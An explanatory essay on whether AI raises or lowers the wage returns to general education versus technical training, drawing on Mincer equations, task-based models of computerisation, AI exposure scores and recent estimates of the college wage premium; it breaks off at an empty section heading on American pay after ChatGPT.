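# Does AI raise or lower the returns to general education compared with technical training?

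## What general education, technical training and their returns mean

General education teaches knowledge and skills that people can use in many occupations, such as writing, mathematics, reasoning and some history or science. Academic secondary schools and liberal arts degrees provide it. Technical training prepares people for the tasks of a particular occupation or technology. Economists have long compared the pay that each brings. The comparison became less settled after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, because systems like it write, calculate and program, which are tasks that both kinds of education prepare people to do.

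Hanushek (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to make good schooling pay better, because people with strong general skills adapt most easily to change. Others expect education to lose value as AI takes over skills that people used to get from it. Some participants in the policy debate would steer students towards skilled trades because they think AI cannot do that work. Defenders of the liberal arts expect judgement to be better paid once answers are easy to get, while defenders of technical degrees expect AI to raise the pay of people who know one field well enough to direct the tools and catch their mistakes. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, argue that AI will reduce the return to years of schooling and increase the return to early practice on the job.

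### What counts as technical, and what counts as general

The word "technical" covers at least three kinds of preparation. A technical degree, such as engineering or accounting, takes several years at a university and usually includes substantial theory. Vocational education takes place below university level, in schools or apprenticeships. The OECD (2018) defines vocational programmes as those that prepare people to enter specific occupations directly, without further training. A short course in a tool, such as a few weeks on using an AI assistant, teaches one piece of technology and may not teach the occupation in which it is used. Evidence that apprenticeships pay well therefore doesn't show that short courses do.

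Researchers also define general and technical education differently. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, compared men with general and vocational education in 11 countries. At secondary level they counted academic programmes as general, and business, trade or vocational programmes as vocational. Beyond secondary school they counted every programme that led to a university degree as general. Their general group therefore includes architects and dentists as well as philosophers, and their results cannot be used to rank a computer science degree against a history degree. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count years of schooling in any field equally, so a year of accounting counts the same as a year of literature.

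"General" has a second meaning in economics. In *Investment in Human Capital*, first published in 1962, Becker (1994) divided training by whether it is useful to other employers. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms, while firm-specific training raises it more in the firm that provides it, as when a new employee learns how one organisation works. Technical training can therefore be general in Becker's sense. His examples of general training are a machinist whose army skills are useful to steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interned at one hospital and can work at others.

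Becker wanted to explain who pays. In a competitive labour market, a firm that taught a portable skill would have to pay the trained worker the market wage or lose that worker, so it could never recover the cost. Trainees pay instead, by accepting a lower wage while they learn:

W₀ = MP₀′ − C

In Becker's theory, firms will share the cost of firm-specific training because they keep part of the gain, but they risk losing their investment if they pay for skills that workers can use elsewhere. The American armed forces paid for such portable skills. They gave well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots much of their training, and they struggled to keep skilled people because civilian employers paid better.

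Skills that transfer between employers protect workers differently from skills that transfer between occupations. A bookkeeper can work for almost any company, but software that does bookkeeping lowers the value of that skill at all of them. General education is supposed to help in this situation by making it easier to change occupation, though whether it does must be tested against evidence.

### The wage equation

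The return to education is the extra pay that education brings. Mincer (1974), in *The Human Capital Earnings Function*, set out the equation that economists still use most often to estimate it:

ln E = ln E₀ + rs + β₁t − β₂t²

E is a person's earnings, E₀ is what the person would earn with no schooling and no experience, s is years of schooling and t is years of work. The natural logarithm, ln, turns equal percentage differences into equal steps. In this equation, each year of school raises pay by roughly the same percentage, r. Each year of work also raises pay, but by less and less as a career goes on, which the squared term represents.

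Mincer fitted the equation to the 1959 earnings of 28,678 white American men outside farming. He estimated r at 0.107, and the figures for experience were 0.081 and 0.0012. Pay therefore grew by about 8% a year at the start of a career and by about 3% a year after two decades. When Mincer left experience out, the estimate of r dropped to 0.070, because men with more schooling have spent less time at work than other men of the same age.

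Economists often quote r in log points, hundredths of a unit on the logarithmic scale. A log point is close to 1% for small changes, but the difference grows for larger ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that, before ChatGPT, a year of schooling brought 7.5 log points of extra pay in the quarter of US occupations most exposed to AI, those whose work overlaps most with what AI can do. Four years bring 4 × 7.5 = 30 log points, or 0.30 on the log scale. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.30 gives 1.35, which means about 35% more pay. If a worker earns $20 an hour, a colleague with four more years of schooling would earn about $27. In the least exposed quarter, a year of schooling brought only 1.7 log points, and four years about 7%. Both estimates compare people within the same occupation, so they leave out any extra pay from schooling that helps someone enter a better-paid occupation.

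Mincer's equation counts only one cost of schooling, the pay that students forgo while they study. Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2003), in *Fifty Years of Mincer Earnings Regressions*, found that American census data from 1940 and 1950 gave his model some support but that data from later decades did not fit it. Once they allowed for taxes, tuition and a less rigid link between schooling and pay, they reached substantially different conclusions about trends in the return to high school and college. The treatment of costs matters when the educations being compared cost different amounts. An apprentice earns a wage while a university student often pays fees, so two educations with the same wage premium can leave their holders with quite different gains.

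### Comparing two returns

The return to general education can rise while falling further behind the return to technical training. Suppose a general degree raises pay by 50% over that of someone with only secondary schooling, and a technical degree raises it by 60%. If AI moved those figures to 55% and 75%, the general degree would pay better than before, but the gap between the two would grow from 10 to 20 percentage points. The college wage premium is the percentage by which graduates' pay exceeds that of people with only secondary schooling, and it can fall even when graduates' pay rises. If graduates' hourly pay went from $30 to $33 while non-graduates' went from $20 to $24, the premium would drop from 50% to 37.5%. Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress that AI could raise educated workers' wages while shrinking the difference that one more year of school makes. Productivity is also distinct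 from pay, since a firm whose staff become more productive may raise their pay, hire more people, hire fewer, or do none of these.

The age at which researchers measure pay can also change the ranking. Deming (2023), in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, used a survey that followed Americans from their teens or early twenties in 1979 to about age 60. The college wage premium rose from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55. Soon after leaving college, graduates moved into professional jobs with little repetitive work. In jobs at the 25th percentile of routineness, real wages were more than 20% higher after 15 years in the job, while at the 75th percentile they barely grew after the fourth year. Because the premium grows with age, Mincer's equation, which uses one r for every age, understates the lifetime return. Training that leads straight into a well-paid first job can therefore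 have a higher return than general education at 25 but a lower one over a career, if the job offers little to learn afterwards. Deming compared graduates of all fields with people who had no degree, so the study shows how such a reversal could happen, but not that general education benefits from one.

Part of the premium may come from selection. Able and determined people tend to stay in school longer, and colleges pick them, so they might have earned more anyway. Another part may come from signalling, where employers pay more for a diploma because they treat it as evidence that its holder is capable and persistent, even if the courses added nothing to the holder's productivity. Only the remainder is a reward for skills learned in class.

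Selection and signalling do not seem to account for most of the premium. Twin and sibling studies reviewed by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, which hold family background roughly constant, still give returns of 9 to 13% per year of schooling. IZA World of Labor's *Estimating the return to schooling using the Mincer equation* describes a comparison of workers who barely passed a high school exit exam with those who barely failed, in which the diploma by itself made little difference to earnings. But this evidence covers schooling as a whole, and the mix of skill, selection and signalling may well differ between a selective liberal arts college and an apprenticeship. AI could also affect only the signal. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that if firms can find out sooner what a worker can do, the premium could shrink even if schooling adds as much to productivity as before.

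### Tasks, and two kinds of knowledge

To work out how a technology might change these returns, economists break jobs into tasks, units of work that a person or a machine may do. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists thousands of tasks, such as an online merchant emailing customers to confirm their purchases. A task is routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules.

A technology substitutes for a skill when it lowers the skill's value, and complements the skill when it raises that value. The same system may do either. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, give the example of telemarketing, where a language model could suggest replies to a human caller while the customer talks, or could make the call itself.

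Much of the argument about schooling depends on the distinction between codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from text, and tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in 1966. For example, a surgeon learns to feel when tissue tension is wrong, and a caseworker learns which clients need closer attention. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use years of schooling as a proxy for codified knowledge and years since leaving school as a proxy for tacit knowledge, and they call both imperfect.

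The distinction between codified and tacit knowledge corresponds poorly to the one between general education and technical training. Programming courses and apprenticeships are both technical training, but a programming course consists largely of material that anyone can find in manuals, while an apprenticeship is mostly practice. A history degree includes many facts that a chatbot can supply, along with years of practice in weighing conflicting evidence.

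### How researchers score exposure to AI

An AI exposure score estimates how far AI could do or speed up the work of an occupation. Felten and colleagues start from abilities. They took 10 applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 human abilities from O*NET, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. Freelance workers on an online platform rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, Aⱼ. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

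exposure of occupation k = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L and I are O*NET's figures for how prevalent and how important ability j is in occupation k. For example, an invented job with two abilities, oral expression (exposure 8, combined weight 20) and arm-hand steadiness (exposure 1, combined weight 5), would score (160 + 5) ÷ 25 = 6.6. Felten and colleagues made a version specific to chatbots by giving every application except language modelling a weight of zero. Telemarketers scored highest in that version, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history.

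Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, measure each occupation's exposure to language models by looking at its tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 classified tasks by whether access to a language model would cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. They marked a task E1 if the model alone would save that much time, E2 if it would take extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. The main score is an average across an occupation's tasks, counting E1 as one, E2 as a half and E0 as zero. Of ten equally weighted tasks, two marked E1 and four marked E2 give a score of (2 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. By this measure, about 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed.

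Neither score shows whether workers gain or lose from AI, and Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to leave that open. Eloundou and colleagues do not separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help with, and they do not forecast when firms will adopt it. They also note that their raters knew language models well but most occupations poorly, and that a list of tasks may omit skills a job tacitly requires. They call it curious that barbers came out with fairly high exposure. The ratings date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a low score is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026.

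The scores also don't separate general from technical education. Eloundou and colleagues found higher exposure in occupations that rely on writing, a staple of general education, and in those that rely on programming. The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Felten and colleagues' scores to college subjects, based on the jobs that graduates hold. The figures below are in standard deviations from the average of nine subject groups.

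| Subject group | Language modelling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and computer science | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Economics and business | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Social sciences | 0.79 | −0.46 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| Engineering and technology | −0.15 | 1.67 |
| Biology and health | −2.02 | −1.09 |

Computer science and social science both score well above average for exposure to language modelling, and engineering moves from slightly below average to the top when the application changes. The scores are more useful for dividing a whole labour market. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use them to compare software developers, financial managers and lawyers with truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. Before ChatGPT, the more exposed workers averaged 3.6 more years of schooling than the less exposed, and they already included both people with technical degrees and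 people with general ones.

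## What earlier computerisation did to general and technical skills

From the 1970s to the 1990s American firms bought computers to do much of their calculating, filing and record-keeping, and from about 1980 the pay gap between college graduates and everyone else widened. This gives less support than it seems to for the idea that AI will reward general education, because nearly all of the evidence compares people who have a degree, in any field, with people who don't. The episode is better evidence of which tasks gained value and which lost it, and both general and technical education prepare people for some tasks of each kind.

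### The tasks that computers took over

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked what computers do that makes employers want more educated workers. They started from the fact that a programmer then had to spell out every step in advance. Computers could therefore do routine tasks, whether manual, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, or cognitive, such as a bookkeeper's calculations. Computers could not do tasks whose rules nobody knew how to write down. Some of these nonroutine tasks, such as driving through city traffic, are easy for most adults. Others fill much of a professional's or manager's day, including analytic tasks such as solving an unfamiliar problem and interactive tasks such as persuading or managing people.

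Cheap computing raises the value of analytic and interactive work, on this account, because that work uses routine work as an input. A lawyer prepares a case better after a full search of the literature, and a manager decides better with up-to-date market figures. A small model captures the idea:

Q = (R + K)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is labour in routine tasks, K is computer capital and N is labour in nonroutine tasks. β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks in production. Because the formula adds R and K, a computer can fully replace a routine worker, and routine wages have to follow the price of computing. If that price falls by 10 log points, so does routine pay. Firms then buy so much computing that nonroutine labour becomes relatively scarce, and the gap between nonroutine and routine pay widens by 10/β log points. With β at 0.5, nonroutine pay rises by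 10 log points and the gap grows by 20. Workers who can do both kinds of task move towards the nonroutine ones.

To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They matched the ratings to census and survey data on who held which job between 1960 and 1998. They then scored each job from 0 to 100 on each type of task by its rank among the jobs of 1960, which made that year's average 50. Between 1970 and 1998 the average rose by 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 points for interactive ones. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 points for routine manual ones. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, routine work had been growing.

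Many things changed in American workplaces over those decades, so the timing alone proves little, but the differences between industries are stronger evidence. Industries that relied most on routine work in 1960 adopted computers fastest. If an industry's routine share of tasks was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960, its share of workers using a computer in 1997 was, on average, about 13 points higher. The industries that computerised fastest also shifted most from routine to nonroutine work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s.

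The shift also happened among people with the same amount of schooling, and even within the same job title. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as also training new staff, doing research on the internet and learning new office software. For someone who stayed in the occupation, a shorthand course had lost most of its value, while the ability to write clearly and learn new software had become more valuable.

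To work out how much of the growing demand for graduates came from these changes, Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated how the share of college-educated workers in a job varies with its tasks, then applied the observed changes in tasks. In their main estimate, the model can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college labour from 1970 to 1998. The result depends on which changes are counted and over which years. Changes in the mix of occupations that they could link to computers account for only 20 to 25% of the shift over the whole period. If the calculation covers just 1980 to 1998 and includes changes within occupations, the computer-related share rises to between 60 and 90%. They call the exercise illustrative because it treats computerisation as imposed on firms, when firms in fact chose their computers and their jobs together. The task measures are also rough. When they replaced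 their measure of routine cognitive work with a broader one, the link to computers was statistically significant only in the most recent decade.

The measures used in this evidence correspond poorly to the division between general and technical education. The analytic score is the level of mathematics that a job requires, and mathematics is taught in every academic school and used daily by engineers. The interactive score reflects how far a job involves directing, controlling and planning activities. Routine cognitive work is work done within set limits, tolerances or standards, and much of what courses in bookkeeping, typing and machining teach is work of this kind. Computerisation therefore favoured some technical training, such as engineering, and reduced the value of other technical training, such as clerical courses.

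General education has not always gained from technological change either. In the nineteenth century, new machinery and large firms raised the demand for clerks, who did routine cognitive work by hand. Clerical work was the typical job for someone with a high school education at the time, and it paid better than production work. For some decades, academic schooling therefore led to better-paid jobs whose tasks computers later took over.

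### The race between education and technology

Demand is only half of what sets a wage premium. If employers want more graduates and colleges supply them just as fast, graduates' relative pay stays where it is. Jan Tinbergen described this as a race between education and technology in 1974, and Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987*, turned the idea into an equation that economists could fit to American data:

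ln(w_C / w_H) = (1/s) × [D − ln(C/H)]

Here w_C and w_H are the pay of college and high school workers, and C and H are the amounts of labour each group supplies. D is the demand for college workers relative to high school workers. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily employers replace one group with the other when relative pay changes. When s is large, employers switch a lot in response to a small change in relative pay, so changes in supply barely move the premium.

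Suppose s is 1.6 and the relative supply of graduates grows by 10 log points while demand stays the same. The premium then falls by 10 ÷ 1.6, or about 6 log points. If graduates initially earned 82% more (60 log points), they would now earn about 71% more (about 54 log points). If demand had also grown by 10 log points, the premium would not have changed.

Autor calls this model "remarkably simple and surprisingly powerful", and it fits most of the twentieth century well. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) estimates s at 1.62 from data for 1914 to 2017. The table gives the paper's results for the last three periods, in log points per year.

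| Period | Growth in relative supply | Growth in relative demand | Change in premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

Each figure in the last column is the gap between demand and supply divided by 1.62. After 1979 demand for graduates grew somewhat faster than before, but growth in their supply slowed by more. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but schooling barely rose among those born in the next 15 years. The rise in the premium after 1979 is the best-known case of technology rewarding education. Comparing 1979–2017 with the four decades before, Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute 62% of the premium's faster growth to slower growth in supply and only 38% to faster growth in demand, which is the part new technology could explain.

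Economists can't observe D directly, so they infer it from pay and supply, and then usually attribute its growth to technology. But weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage also widened pay gaps after 1980, and this method includes their effect in D as if it were demand for graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz acknowledge this but still think technology was the main cause, because firms and industries kept hiring a larger share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) describes two technological explanations: Katz and Murphy's, in which new technology made graduates more productive, and one by Krusell and colleagues, in which equipment of all kinds became cheap from the 1970s and graduates were better at using it.

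The equation's main lesson for someone choosing between two educations is that the return to either a technical certificate or a degree depends on how many other people have the same training. But C counts engineers and philosophers together, so the model can't show which of their educations has the higher return.

### The college premium since 1980

Goldin and Katz (2007) found in *The Race between Education and Technology* that the college wage premium shrank in stages for much of the twentieth century but had returned to its 1915 level by 2005. Most of the recovery came between 1980 and 2000. College graduates earned about 39% more than high school graduates in 1980 and 79% more in 2000, according to McKay (2025) in *What happened to the college wage premium?*. By 2023 the premium was slightly lower than in 2000, while the price of a four-year degree, including room and board, had risen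 by 40%, so the return after costs has probably fallen.

Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, fitted the race model to data for 1961 to 1996 and projected it forward. By 2023 it predicted a premium about 25 log points above the real one. They attribute most of the stall to demand rather than supply, because the share of the labour force with a degree was already growing in the 1980s, when the premium was rising fast. In their estimates, demand for graduates grew more slowly after the mid-1980s and pulled the premium down from about 2010.

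They also found that firms had become more willing to hire high school graduates in place of college graduates. Their estimate of s rose from about 2.5 in the years up to 1996 to about 6 afterwards. A 10 log point increase in the supply of college graduates lowers the premium by 4 log points when s is 2.5, but by less than 2 when s is 6. McKay raises the possibility that this change happened because computers were no longer limited to college graduates once nearly everyone carried a smartphone.

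This result calls for some caution because the preferred model of Bengali and colleagues lets both demand and s follow a curve over time, and a flexible curve will fit a bend in the data whatever caused it. Online job postings offer some separate support. For every posting that did not require a degree, there were 1.2 that did in 2010 and 0.6 in 2020. Bengali told McKay that she would not attribute the slowdown specifically to AI, since it began long before ChatGPT.

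Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, propose an explanation for both the rise and the stall of the college premium. Using text-based data on new technologies, they find that a technology needs highly skilled workers when it is new and fewer of them as it ages. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. In a model with this pattern, the college premium rises by 32% and begins to fall back in the 2010s. The model also reproduces the premium's rise mainly in cities and first among young workers. If they are right, the newness of computers raised graduates' pay more than the computers themselves did, and AI could raise it again while firms are still working out how to use the technology.

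In the latest estimates, the college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. They come from a study by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). On the log scale usual for such series, graduates' earnings advantage fell from about 87% to about 78%. The race model implies that this was the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that begins in 1914. After 2022, wages grew more slowly in occupations with high exposure to AI, where graduates are concentrated. The study links about 28% of the fall in the premium to this slower growth, or roughly 1.4 of the 5.1 log points. It describes the link as noncausal, and the blog's own comment is that AI is not driving the change.

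Bengali and colleagues use a different survey and find a slight rise in the premium between the pandemic and 2023, so these figures do not continue their series. They calculate weekly pay from annual earnings, and note that researchers who used hourly pay from monthly surveys had found faster gains for less educated workers over the same period. A fall of five log points in four years is large, but it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it until the two kinds of data agree.

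The average premium is also a poorer guide to the return on any particular degree than it used to be. Autor, Goldin and Katz found that most of the growth in wage inequality since 2000 has been among people with the same level of education, with the largest part among college graduates. Postgraduate education accounts for some of the spread. In 1980 a year of it raised pay by 6.7 log points, slightly less than a year of college did. By 2017 it raised pay by 17.6 log points, against 14.1 for a year of college. Some postgraduate education, such as law and medical school, is training for an occupation, so part of the apparent rise in the return to college is a return to the professional training that follows it.

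### Pencils, test scores and social skills

Early evidence on computer skills seemed to strongly favour technical training. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, found that Americans who used a computer at work in the 1980s earned 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who did not. If using the computer caused the difference, a short computing course would have been an excellent investment.

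DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the exercise with German surveys that also asked about other tools. Computer users in Germany had a wage advantage much like the American one, but so did people who used calculators, telephones or pencils, and people who worked sitting down. Almost every adult can use a pencil, so employers could not have been paying extra for that skill. Better-paid people more often have desk jobs, where they use both pencils and computers. Computer skills may still have been valuable, but a wage gap between users and non-users of a tool cannot measure the value of learning it. The same objection applies to any claim that people who use AI at work earn more because they use it.

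Some findings also complicate the case for general education. *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination* (Castex and Dechter, 2014) compared young Americans working in the 1980s with a later generation working in the 2000s, both of whom had taken the same kind of cognitive test. Test scores had a 30 to 50% larger effect on wages in the earlier generation, but the return to education was higher in the 2000s. If schooling paid mainly because it went with the reasoning and mathematics that such tests measure, the two should have moved together. Employers in the 2000s were evidently also paying graduates for something else, which could have been occupational knowledge, social skill or the diploma itself.

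Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for cognitive work in the United States began to fall around 2000, while the number of graduates kept growing. In their account, firms need many highly skilled people while they are building and installing a new technology, and fewer once it is in place. Graduates who could no longer find cognitive jobs took work that less educated people used to do, pushing some of those people into even less skilled jobs or out of work. The college premium can stay high in such a period because prospects without a degree have worsened, even though a degree leads to a less skilled job than before. A degree may still be worth having for an individual student, but the premium is no longer evidence that employers need more of what colleges teach.

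Social skill may be one of the things employers began to pay for instead. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of US employment between 1980 and 2012. The share of jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction, including many in science and engineering, fell by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew most strongly in jobs that required both. He argues that people in teams divide work according to what each does best, and that social skill makes this easier. Computers took over the routine parts of jobs, and much of the remaining work had to be done with colleagues.

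Liberal arts colleges often cite findings like these, which are evidence against a narrow technical education, but equally against a general education that avoids mathematics. Deming measured individuals' social skills partly by how sociable they said they were and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school. His results show that people with these skills earned a growing premium, but not that a literature seminar makes anyone more sociable than a building apprenticeship does.

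### When technical training paid

Technical training did well where it taught the new technology early. In the late 1980s Germany changed the rules of a metalworking apprenticeship so that apprentices would learn to run computer-controlled machine tools. In *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018) found that people who had trained in the same trade under the old rules suffered lasting losses in earnings once the newly trained apprentices entered the labour market. Both groups had trained for the same occupation for the same length of time, but only the newer curriculum included the new machines.

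The reform is evidence against the idea that computerisation always favoured general education, since a vocational school could teach the skill that complemented computers as well as a university could. It also shows the risk of relying on such a skill, because the workers who lost out had also been properly trained, but a few years too early. German workplaces otherwise changed much as American ones did, although apprenticeships are far more common in Germany. A study by Spitz of German data for 1979 to 1999, cited by Autor, Levy and Murnane, found that computers replaced repetitive manual and cognitive work and complemented analytical and interactive work.

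Pay in new occupations also fits the pattern of early gains that fade. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) presents estimates by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller of how much more people earned between 2011 and 2023 in occupations that had appeared since 1970 than in older ones. The premium was about 9% in technology-linked occupations added to the census index since 2000, about 3.5% in those added in the 1980s and 1990s, and close to zero in those added in the 1970s. Deming and Noray find a similar fading over the careers of graduates in fast-changing technical fields. The people who enter a new occupation first may be unusually able, so a course that leads into one may not raise pay by the full 9%.

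A person with technical training can earn higher wages for a decade or two and then need to retrain. General education would have the advantage if it made that retraining easier, as its defenders believe. Studies of computerisation do not settle whether it does, because almost none of them follow generally and technically educated people through the same change.

### Where the precedent breaks

The routine-task model assumes that computers need explicit instructions, and Autor, Levy and Murnane tied that assumption to the technology of their day. In 2003 they wrote that very few computer-based technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had observed in 1999 that language programs had trouble with idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences. In a footnote they noted that neural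 networks, which learn patterns from examples, had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

Today's language models are neural networks, which can produce a persuasive letter without anyone writing down the rules for one. The reason analytic and interactive tasks were safe from computers therefore no longer holds. In the economic model, computer capital entered only the routine term, R + K, so routine pay had to follow the price of computing. If AI can also replace people in nonroutine tasks, it belongs in the nonroutine term too, and pay for those tasks would follow the price of AI in the same way. The scarce input would then be whatever AI still could not do.

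*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the overlap has moved in this direction. It compares two AI exposure scores with the task measures economists developed to study computerisation. The older score, from 2018, is based on raters' judgements of how suitable each work activity was for machine learning. Occupations that score high on it tend to involve a lot of routine cognitive work. Among people entering American job-training programmes, the most common previous jobs in the top fifth were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. By this score, AI appears to affect the same kind of work as earlier computerisation. The newer score, developed by Eloundou and colleagues for language models, rises with both routine and nonroutine cognitive work.

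The difference may come partly from what raters were asked, since raters for the older score judged whether a machine could learn an activity, not how much time it would save. Exposure also doesn't determine whether pay rises or falls. Autor and Thompson argue that this depends on whether machines take over the expert or the inexpert part of a job. But Hyman and colleagues show that cognitive work can no longer be treated as sheltered just because it is nonroutine.

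In the first wage data from AI-exposed jobs, the return to schooling also moved in the opposite direction from the computer era. Between 1980 and 2000, the return to a year of college in the United States rose from 7.6 to 12.6 log points, according to Autor, Goldin and Katz. Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that after the release of ChatGPT, the return to a year of schooling in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations. The change is small and covers less than four years, whereas computers took decades to spread. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare more and less exposed jobs over the same months, so a slowdown in demand for graduates that affected all jobs equally could not have caused the fall.

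## When AI supplies the knowledge that schools teach

The return to schooling may have fallen after ChatGPT because schools teach a lot of knowledge that can be written down, and chatbots now give much of it to anyone who asks. Employers therefore have less reason to pay extra for it. The Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, applies this argument to new graduates, who have book-learning but little experience. Tasks that need this kind of knowledge are the more skilled part of a junior employee's job but the less skilled part of an experienced colleague's, so AI can replace the junior employee while helping the experienced one.

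Levy Yeyati and colleagues turned the argument into a model and tested it on American pay data. In the model, the fall in the return to schooling comes from one assumption, which is easier to defend for some kinds of education than for others.

### How the model works

A worker gets codified knowledge, E, from schooling and practical knowledge, T, from years of work. AI adds codified knowledge of its own, M. Output depends on the total of codified knowledge and on practice:

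output = F(E + M, T)

Most of the argument depends on the plus sign, which means that a method supplied by AI fully replaces the worker's own knowledge of that method, just as computers fully replace routine labour in Autor, Levy and Murnane's model. Practice stays separate because, by assumption, AI cannot supply it. Within an occupation, each worker's pay is proportional to what they contribute.

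Suppose that a year of school raises E by a proportion λ (lambda), such as 10%. Because E is only part of the total, the total rises by less, namely by λ times h, where h = E/(E + M) is the human share of codified knowledge. Output then rises by θ (theta) times that amount, where θ is the percentage by which output grows when codified knowledge grows by 1%. The return to a year of schooling is therefore:

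r = λ × θ × h

Without AI, M is zero and h is 1. If λ is 0.10 and θ is 0.75, the return is 0.075, or 7.5 log points. If AI lowers h to 0.927, the return drops to 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.927, or about 6.95 log points. For this drop, M needs to be only about 8% of the worker's own codified knowledge. The values of λ and θ are illustrative, chosen to match the return that Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate for exposed occupations before ChatGPT.

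This calculation holds θ fixed, but AI could also change θ. If firms cannot easily substitute codified knowledge for practice, an abundance of codified knowledge lowers θ, and the return to schooling falls further. If they can, θ rises and offsets part of the fall, but never all of it. The model therefore predicts a lower return to schooling however easily firms can substitute one kind of knowledge for the other, as long as AI's knowledge can replace the worker's.

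The prediction for experience needs a stronger assumption, that codified knowledge is a poor substitute for practice. If so, a larger share of pay goes to practice as codified knowledge becomes abundant. Early experience gains the most because people learn fastest in their first years at work. But some experience is knowledge of particular software and procedures, which AI can make obsolete. The return to experience can therefore rise for people early in their careers and fall for people later on.

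The plus sign also implies that AI adds the same amount of knowledge for everyone. If better-educated people got more out of AI, schooling would raise M as well as E, and its return could go up. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that gives the model some support on this point. Access to an AI assistant narrowed the gap in task performance between people with more and less education, but the gap re-emerged in a follow-up exercise without AI. Participants who used the assistant intensively did well on the main task regardless of effort, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. AI thus replaced some of the participants' own knowledge in finishing the task, but not in learning from it. The experiment measured performance, not pay, so it cannot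 show how employers would respond.

### A smaller premium with higher pay

In the model, the premium can also shrink while everyone's pay rises. Suppose two workers have the same experience, but the second has four more years of school. With the values of λ and θ above, the second worker has about 1.49 units of codified knowledge for each unit the first has. If the first earns $20 an hour, the second earns about $27. If AI then adds half a unit to each worker's codified knowledge, the first worker's grows by 50% and the second's by only 34%, so their pay rises to about $27.10 and $33.50. The premium drops from 35% to 24%, while the gap in dollars shrinks only slightly, from about $7 to $6.40.

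In this example the price of what they produce stays the same. If everyone in an occupation produces more but customers don't want to buy more, prices may fall and reduce pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore make no prediction about average pay.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also expect the gap to narrow, but for a different reason. They argue that AI simplifies tasks, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills to do. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, they expect all workers to benefit and lower-skilled workers' wages to rise fastest. The costs of adopting AI are highest for lower-skilled workers, which reduces but does not eliminate this equalising effect. These are results from a model rather than observed changes in pay.

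*Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium* derives a more general condition: AI lowers the premium if it can replace high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers can. By this reasoning, the effect on graduates depends on how well AI does their work compared with the low-skill workers who already competed for it, not just on how capable AI is.

### American pay after ChatGPT

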